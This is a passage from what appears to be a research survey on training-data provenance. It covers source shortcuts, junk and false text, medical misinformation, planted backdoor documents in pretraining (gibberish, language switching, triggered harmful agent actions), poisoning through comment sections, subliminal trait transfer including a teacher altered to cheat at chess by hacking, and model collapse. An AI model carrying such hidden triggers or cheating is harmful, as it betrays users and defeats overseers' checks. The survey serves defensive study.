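| Uses the phrase and the hospital's style | 85% | 70% | 180 of 500 | 420 of 500 |
| Uses only the phrase | 80% | 80% | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

The first model looks better in any test that has the old disease rates, so a developer would probably choose it.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this change provenance shift. They use X for the text, Y for the label and Z for the source, and assume that the source influences both the text and the label (X ← Z → Y). Provenance shift occurs when this structure stays the same but

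P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z).

In the example, P(disease | Hospital A) falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The model can still identify the hospital from a note's style, but the disease rate it learned for that hospital is out of date.

To avoid the problem, a model's predictions should not depend on the source once the true label is known, which Tan and colleagues write as f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The second model meets this condition because it finds 80% of sick patients at both hospitals. The first model fails it because it finds 80% at Hospital A but none at Hospital B.

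#### Evidence from chest X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this problem in real medical data. They treated four public collections of chest X-rays as four hospitals and used nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained a model on one hospital's data, then added a second hospital's data and tested on both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, sick and healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

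Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of cases, even though the test included patients from that hospital. When the researchers kept the amount of training data the same, the share rose to 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases where accuracy fell in the original comparison, the models improved on patients whose diagnosis matched the usual pattern for their hospital and got worse on the others. This pattern would be expected if the models' predictions depended partly on the hospital.

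#### Breaking the link between source and label

The simplest remedy is to make each label the same share of every source's training data. A developer in the two-hospital example could keep 100 sick and 100 healthy patients from each hospital. The writing style would then carry no information about the disease, and the best model would use only the phrase.

Tan and colleagues compared this approach with more complex methods on three tasks: detecting drug abuse in medical notes, predicting deaths from medical notes, and detecting hate speech. Each task used data from two sources. In the training data, the label to be detected was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed this. They tuned every method with 16 random searches and ran it with five seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, two ways of balancing the data, and LISA,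 the best of the more complex methods on average.

| Method | Drug abuse | Deaths | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating examples from smaller groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples from larger groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| LISA, which blends training examples | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Balancing does well because it removes the correlation that makes the shortcut useful. Many of the other methods leave that correlation in the data and try to stop the model from using it, which is difficult when using it improves predictions during training. Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem either, even when the researchers used the test results to choose the stopping point.

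Balancing also has drawbacks. In the two-hospital example, it would discard 1,600 of 2,000 notes, and the resulting model would be five points less accurate if the disease rates never changed. With hundreds of sources, some may have few or no examples of a label. Even after balancing, worst-group accuracy for predicting deaths was only 0.47. Compton and colleagues found that balancing often helped with X-rays but sometimes gave worse results than training on data from one hospital, or from both without balancing. Balancing also requires the developer to know which source each example came from.

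### When to expect variety, dilution or a shortcut

A new source is most likely to add useful variety if it contains something that will appear in use but is rare in the training data. Renditions added this kind of variety to a set of photos. A developer can check for this by comparing samples from the source with examples of the intended use.

Dilution is more likely when the existing data already suits the task well and the new data suits it less. The risk is greatest when the amount of training is fixed, because each new example then replaces a better one. The risk also depends on the task. The same Reddit images could make one model worse at recognising drawings and another better at recognising objects in odd positions.

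A model can learn a shortcut only if it can recognise the source and the label is more common in some sources than in others. The first condition is easy to meet, since neural networks can often identify which dataset an image came from. Developers can check the second by counting labels in each source. Models are also more likely to use shortcuts when the real task is hard. In the X-ray study, the rates of both pneumonia and an enlarged heart differed widely between hospitals. Adding a hospital nearly always helped models detect enlarged hearts, which are easier to see, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia.

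One source can have more than one of these effects, and an average score may hide the harm. Developers should therefore check results for each combination of source and label separately, and test with different label rates. Tan and colleagues built test sets with a range of label rates and found that worst-group accuracy fell in nearly a straight line as the rates moved away from those in training. A developer could therefore use a few tests to estimate how a model would perform if the rates changed after release.

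## What false and worthless text does to a language model

A source ablation measures what a whole source contributes, but not which of its pages helped or harmed the model. To find that out, researchers have trained models on text whose faults they control. Worthless text, such as lists of product serial numbers, contains nothing the model will need. False text contains honest or careless errors. Planted text is added by somebody who wants the model to misbehave. The harm depends on the text's percentage of the training data in some cases and on the number of documents in others.

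### Worthless text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store. They invented people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Software wrote short biographies from these facts, with varied wording. A model could not guess random facts from general knowledge, so the researchers knew exactly how much there was to learn.

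They measured knowledge in bits. A fact with two equally likely values is worth one bit, and a fact with four is worth two. Each invented person had one of about 212 trillion combinations of facts, which is worth 47.6 bits. The number of bits a model has stored about a person is

log₂(S / e^loss),

where S is the number of possible combinations and the loss is the sum of −log p over the person's facts. If the model has narrowed the possibilities to 1,000 equally likely combinations, e^loss is 1,000 and the model has stored about 37.6 bits. The full measure also counts the people's names.

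Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, whatever their shape, could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each had appeared only 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of about 3.8 million invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk text, which made up seven-eighths of the new training data. It consisted of biographies of other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model rarely saw the same person twice. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as before. Much longer training recovered most of the loss.

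| Appearances of each useful fact | Share of junk | Length of training | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 7/8 | 8 | 1/20 |
| 300 | 7/8 | 24 | 1/3 |
| 600 | 7/8 | 48 | 2/3 |
| 1,000 | 7/8 | 80 | About 3/4 |

The last two columns are relative to the first row.

The junk was worthless because each person in it appeared too rarely for the model to remember, though it was as true as the useful text. When the junk described only 1,000 people, repeated constantly, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. A spam message copied a million times may therefore do less harm than a million pages of unique, random details, although both waste computing time. Labeling the useful text with a marker similar to a domain name also reduced the loss of useful knowledge from twentyfold to twofold.

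Most web text is not random, and a model can always learn more from it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with educational web pages in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). A 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, which had four times as many biographies to learn, memorized almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%.

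Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Using capacity for a common pattern in web text lowers the loss on many tokens, while using it for one person's birth city lowers the loss only when that person appears. Below a certain frequency, storing the birth city lowers the total loss less than using the same capacity for other patterns, so the model doesn't learn it. Larger models have room for rarer facts, so their threshold is lower.

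In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the random junk contained almost nothing the model could learn, so it did not compete for space in the same way. This is probably why longer training worked there.

The 30% threshold applies only to that model and that set of biographies. More generally, learning depends on how often each fact appears. Gu and colleagues could make a model remember more people by randomly discarding some of the biographies, because the remaining ones then appeared more often. A developer might teach a small model more facts from an encyclopedia by training it on only part of the text. Because of the threshold, source ablations on small models could also show no benefit from a reference work that a large model would learn from.

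### False text

Training loss does not measure truth, yet models often pick the right answer from contradictory text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) studies this with maths problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. The paper notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to favour the correct one, whereas a model that only matched frequencies would give both the same probability. As its title suggests, a likely reason is that one rule of arithmetic predicts all the right answers, while unrelated mistakes have to be memorised one by one.

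That advantage could disappear if the mistakes also follow a rule, as accidental errors often do. The paper identifies internally consistent errors as a case where models may fail. If a thousand pages convert miles to kilometres with the same wrong factor, a model can learn the wrong rule as easily as the right one.

Most facts about people and places do not follow from a rule, but the surrounding text may still give a model clues about whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles whose events annotators had labelled true or false. About 2.1% of events with a definite label were false. The chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.09%, twice what it would be if false events were scattered at random. After one false statement on a page, a model can therefore predict the rest better by giving further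 false statements a higher probability. This evidence is indirect, because labels of this type usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting was cancelled would count as false.

#### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical text to a popular training dataset to test its effect. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of their study by the US health agency AHRQ, says that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in that study, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with misinformation raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

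The researchers were simulating an attack, but the same pages written by a sincere believer would have changed the model's parameters in the same way.

Benchmarks can miss this kind of damage because they cover many subjects and the false text may concern only a few. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found a similar problem in fine-tuning, where versions of GPT-4o trained on poisoned medical examples scored close to clean versions on medical benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers and hospitals should not rely on benchmark scores as their main sign of safety and should also compare a model's answers with medical databases.

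Alber and colleagues tried such a comparison using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes". Software can extract the medical claims from an answer and flag any that the graph does not support. According to Artsi and colleagues, the check caught 91.9% of harmful answers and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, so these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The check also depends on the quality of the graph, since an outdated one would flag correct claims about new treatments.

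### Planted text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published experiment on planted pretraining text at the time, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

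The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point. A rise of more than 50 after the phrase meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to produce a working backdoor.

Each model trained on about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models trained on more of it. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but they worked about equally well. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference, so the result does not depend only on larger models learning faster.

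Two other behaviours followed the same pattern. In one test, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, a chatbot learned during fine-tuning to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

#### A source can be 99.99% sound and still matter

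In a collection the size of Olmo 3's deduplicated web data, 250 documents would be one in every 39 million. A website with 2.5 million pages could contain all 250 and still be correctly rated 99.99% reliable.

Someone other than the site's owner may also have planted the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they put test comments into saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the filters used for Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages concerned passed the filters. About 0.13% of the crawled pages could therefore carry a stranger's comment into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo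 3's data.

Text collected from a newspaper's domain therefore includes paragraphs that the newspaper did not write. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately during text extraction, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added comments. Advertisements were much less of a concern, because their text is usually missing from the pages Common Crawl saves.

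#### Larger models and subtler behaviour

It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has a trillion. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the planted documents had been spread through training.

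Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour on models that act as agents and run commands on a computer. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted, then put the models through a full course of clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often a model took the attacker's harmful action at least once in 32 attempts. One trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, and the other was a rare string of characters.

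| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three model sizes were trained on the same amounts of planted and clean text, so the larger models were more vulnerable at an equal dose. Without a trigger, the models almost never took the harmful action, and their scores on general tests stayed within a point of a clean model's. The backdoor was barely visible right after pretraining, so testing the models at that stage would probably have missed it. It emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the models to act as agents.

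But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500 documents, the largest model responded to the rare trigger on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full amount. Each smaller amount had a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, 250 documents reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, while ten times as many had only a faint effect here. More complex behaviour seems to require more planted text, at least at this model size.

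Planted opinions seem to fade more easily. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, making such text 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning brought it down to 54.0%, only 2.6 points above a clean model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

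Larger models therefore lost more of a planted opinion but showed more of a planted action. This may be because an opinion affects ordinary conversation, so clean fine-tuning can change it, while a triggered action never comes up in clean fine-tuning and so is not corrected. But the experiments used different models and fine-tuning data, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Why true text is not always the most useful

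False text can make a model state falsehoods, so fine-tuning on verified facts should make it more accurate. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on text it wrote itself worked better than using Wikipedia text. The three chatbots tested had about 7 billion parameters each and had to write biographies, summarise the plots of books and films, and explain medical terms.

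The researchers prepared the models' own text in four steps:

1. The model wrote ten answers about each subject.
2. Software split the answers into single claims.
3. A filter removed claims that seemed false.
4. Another model joined the remaining claims into new training text.

One of the two filters tested kept a claim if the Wikipedia text supported it. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model treats a claim as true. Training the probe still required some trusted data, in the form of a small amount of verified text about other subjects.

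The table shows the percentage of claims in the models' later answers that Wikipedia supported, averaged over the three models.

| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| Wikipedia text | 41.3% | 27.2% | 49.9% |
| Own text, filtered using Wikipedia | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| Own text, filtered with the probe | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

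The probe let through more false claims than the Wikipedia filter, but the resulting models were more accurate. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made two of the three models less accurate on plots.

Some of the gain over the original models came from saying less. On biographies, Mistral, one of those models, went from 63 claims per answer to about 10 and refused to answer 29% of the time. But saying less does not explain the advantage over training on Wikipedia text, which made answers equally short and refusals nearly as common (27%), yet left only 54.9% of claims supported, compared with 76.6%.

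A likelier explanation is that Wikipedia contains many facts the model does not know. The opening of an article on a minor politician may give a birthplace and three committee posts that the model never learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning is usually too short to teach thousands of such facts, since each fact had to appear 100 to 1,000 times to be learned in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. But it can teach the model to write specific details whether or not it knows them. Fine-tuning on text that matches what the model already knows teaches it to state what it knows and leave out the rest. Earlier studies of short question-answering also found that training on correct but unfamiliar facts could make models invent more.

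Models get their knowledge from pretraining on accurate text, so this result does not make Wikipedia a worse source than a chatbot. A source can be valuable in pretraining, where its facts may appear hundreds of times, but harmful in fine-tuning, where the model sees most of them only a few times. The result also concerns a model's own carefully filtered text, so it is not evidence that model-written text is safe in general.

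### When the share matters and when the count does

The share of bad text matters most when bad text competes with good text. Random junk competes for training time, and ordinary web text competes with rare facts for space in the model. Corrupted text also lowers a model's general quality according to its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different corrupted shares ε and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase was approximately

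Δ = C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For a smooth loss and a model trained to its best possible state, they proved that a should normally be 2, so halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, a was not a whole number. If it is below 2, as in the mechanism they propose, small amounts of corruption do more damage than the smooth theory predicts.

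The number of bad documents matters when the good text contains nothing that contradicts them. If a rare trigger phrase appears only in planted documents, for example, clean text cannot counteract them, whether there are a billion tokens of it or a trillion, because none of it concerns the phrase.

Other results fall in between. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, about 260,000 planted tokens shifted the preferences of a 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points before fine-tuning. About 284,000 shifted those of a 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, even though their share of the training data was a tenth as large. The number of planted tokens therefore predicted the shift better than their share did, although the larger model may also have learned more from each example.

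The effect of false claims probably depends more on their share of the text about a topic than on their share of the whole collection. Suppose a collection has 100 billion tokens, of which 10 million concern a rare disease. If a million of those are false, they make up 0.001% of the collection but 10% of the text about the disease. A million false tokens about the Second World War would hardly matter, because the collection would have far more text on that topic. Small languages are similarly vulnerable, since a few sites can supply most of their text.

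Developers can lower the share of junk in the training data by filtering it out and giving better sources more weight. This works less well against a backdoor, because a source given less weight may still supply enough planted documents to create one. If a source contains 500 planted documents and the developer uses a random half of it, about 250 will remain.

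## When the source is another model

A language model can write text that is correct in every line and still pass its faults to another model trained on that text. The text does not show what those faults are or which sources the first model learned from. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that biases can spread this way, and that a model can also pass on proprietary material that was unintentionally included in its training data.

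In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher) by training on data the teacher supplies. Distillation is a standard way to build small, cheap models, so many developers depend on a teacher whose training data they have never seen.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with that trait. They named this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment using the original code:

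1. They gave a model a standing instruction such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time."
2. This teacher continued 30,000 sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter rejected anything except correctly formatted numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these numbers, without the instruction.
5. They asked this student neutral questions about its favourite animal and compared it with a control student, trained on numbers from a model that had received no such instruction.

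The effect appeared again and was sometimes very large. When the trait was a preference for Donald Trump, a student based on the Chinese model Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the results varied a lot. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers told to love those animals. Google's Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and the French model Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves carried preferences less strongly than numbers did.

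The numbers looked ordinary. Both kinds of teacher favoured sequences of consecutive digits, such as 123. A simple classifier trained to tell their output apart scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that more complicated behaviour can pass between models too. They taught one teacher model to count letters and another to answer in French whenever a request contained a female name. They altered a third so that it cheated at a chess game that a model could win only by hacking.

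| Behaviour | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| French after a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

For the French and chess results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point, which carry more information than the text alone. A developer who downloads a finished dataset usually gets only the text. With text alone, the French behaviour needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and it peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Letter counting, which the student could already do, though poorly, needed only 11,000 ordinary answers.

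### Does the student have to share the teacher's starting point?

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. They also proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If the teacher differs from the starting model mainly in one trait, such as a preference for owls, that step also moves the student towards the trait.

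*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and the vector also slightly changes the numbers the model writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher almost eliminated the transfer. The vectors for four animals, including frogs and giraffes, could not change a model's stated preference, and preferences for those animals did not transfer either.

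Different models represent the same concept in different ways, so one model's vector usually helps little in imitating another's numbers. This fits a test by Dubiński and colleagues, in which a Nemotron student learned nothing about letter counting from a Qwen teacher's answers. But a single vector may not explain everything, since the best one they found for letter counting reached 48.8% accuracy, well below the best student.

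But the shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose histories they could compare. They counted how many students were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
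|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The typical effect between different models was small, though the largest gain in the fourth row was 61 points. The strongest transfers between Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Using a different base model therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

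It is also unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained every parameter, and it also depended on the standing instruction. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the instruction used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instruction. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training every parameter, but their model had only 160 million parameters.

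Most studies have also tested simple preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such tests cannot distinguish a student that has come to prefer owls from one that has only become more likely to mention them. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that complex transfer is possible, but do not claim that it is common in commercial training.

### What inspecting the data can miss

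These experiments support the limited claim that reading or filtering examples one at a time cannot replace knowing which model produced them, because no single sequence of numbers contains anything a reviewer would object to. Developers can test the student afterwards, but they have to know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's own trait may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that auditing one batch in isolation can also miss harm that appears only when the batch is combined with other data.

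Sometimes, though, the signal is visible in aggregate statistics. Tang and colleagues measured how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in another model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. In Pythia models, these sequences carried 40–92% of the preference. In OLMo models, they carried only 5–36%, so most of the signal there must have been in how the numbers were arranged or matched to the prompts.

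*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), presents a way to find a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher, covering different tasks, and record how the parameters change each time. The task-specific changes differ between datasets, but a trait should push the parameters the same way every time, so they look for the most consistent direction of change. Exaggerating that direction made the model mention the hidden favourite animal in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

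The method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher, and the developer can't group datasets by teacher unless someone recorded which model wrote each one.

### How repeated copying loses rare cases

A model trained on another model's text can also lose information. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a decline, called model collapse, that occurs when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

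A model trained on another model's output can get worse for three reasons. A finite sample can miss rare cases by chance, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best possible model. The first is enough to cause the decline without the other two.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, three of which are about a rare disease. A perfect model learns that 0.3% of documents are about the disease, and writes 1,000 new ones at random. On average three will be about the disease, but it could be one or six, and the chance of none is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. If there is only one, the next model learns a frequency of 0.1%, and its chance of writing none in another 1,000 documents is about 37%. Once a model writes no documents about the disease, later models cannot recover it, because each trains only on the documents written by the one before.

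| Generations | Chance of losing a topic with 3 documents | Chance of losing a topic with 30 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 5 | 39% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 76% | 6% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives a formula for this kind of model. An item that appears λ times in the original data has a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/k) of surviving k generations. An item that appears in 30 documents has at least a 95% chance of surviving ten generations, so common words and facts would last a long time.

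*Position* (2025) makes a similar point about total collapse, where only one kind of output remains. In the simple model, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to D log N, for D samples and N equally common outcomes. With 1,000 documents and 1,000 topics, that means thousands of generations. The paper concludes that, on this model, total collapse is almost no threat at present. But the rare disease would more likely than not disappear within ten generations, and average quality might hardly change.

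Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity on similar text from 115 to 34. They then had each model write a dataset of the same size for the next one. Later models still learned part of the task but did worse on the original text. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

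### Keeping the original data

These experiments mostly replaced old data with new, whereas developers more often add to what they have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The loss on test text rose when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the original data and all the later output were kept.

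Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with a growing amount of synthetic text. Performance still declined, but more slowly, so keeping the original text mattered, not just the amount of data.

A simple linear model shows why. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If data accumulates, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its random errors add only 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first model's.

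| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

In these experiments, image models called variational autoencoders still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses. The "real" data for the language models was TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The language results therefore show the value of keeping the original dataset, but do not test whether human writing has special value.

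Later studies disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as avoided if the error stays below a fixed limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, which a model could fail even with its error below that limit, if it does much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical work in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further data from improving a model.

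According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), studies that mix real and synthetic data have found effects ranging from serious harm to a benefit, depending on the setting. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that enough human data can prevent collapse, but that small, fixed proportions of it do not. To keep enough human data, developers need to know which of their data is human.

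### How much text is machine-written

Model-written fine-tuning datasets are easier to count than model-written web pages, because dataset creators often say how they produced the text. In the Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit, models had written about an eighth of the commercially usable datasets and nearly half of the restricted ones. More than half of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens were synthetic. These figures do not describe the whole field.

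For the web, researchers have to estimate the share with detectors, since pages rarely state whether a model wrote them. The result is very sensitive to a detector's mistakes. If a detector catches a share h of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (h − f).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages and flags 8% of all pages. If it wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, then 4% of all pages are machine-written. If it wrongly flags 2%, the share is nearly 8%. An estimate also needs a clear definition of "machine-written", because a person may have used a model only to translate a page or correct its grammar.

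### Restoring a missing label

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to identify text from a model. A detector looks for patterns in finished text, sometimes using the suspected model's own probabilities. It needs no help from the model's developer, but it can give only a probable answer. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer adds when the model writes. It can identify the model more definitely, but only if the developer added one and it survives later editing.

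In one common watermark design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each point, and the model slightly favours one half. Text without the watermark should use the favoured half about 50% of the time. If 140 of 200 tokens come from that half, the probability of a count at least that high by chance is less than one in a hundred million. For 14 of 20 tokens, the proportion is the same but the probability is about 6%, so short texts are hard to identify. If somebody rewrites half of the 200 tokens, the expected count falls to about 120, and roughly one in 350 texts without the watermark would reach that count by chance.

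Text with no detectable watermark may still have come from a model. The model may never have added one, or translation may have removed it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human documents as model-written would mislabel up to 97 million of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated web data. The nine datasets that Pang and colleagues list for developing and testing detectors date from 2020 to 2023, so they contain no text from current models. A detector tuned on them may do worse on newer writing.

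A correct "machine-written" label could help a developer deal with model collapse, where the main task is to separate synthetic text from the original data. To assess the risk of subliminal learning, the developer also needs to know which base model produced the text. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share provenance information, because otherwise newcomers may struggle if they lack web data from before language models became widespread.

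### When the producer is known and the answers can be checked

Synthetic data is much less risky when the developer chose the teacher, kept its instructions and can test its output. For example, a teacher can write ten solutions to each programming problem, and software can keep those that pass a set of tests. The tests add information that the teacher did not supply, so the selected solutions can be more accurate than the teacher's average output. A developer can also request more examples of rare cases, which random sampling would tend to lose. In the fine-tuning experiments on factual accuracy, training on a model's own filtered text worked better than training on Wikipedia's.

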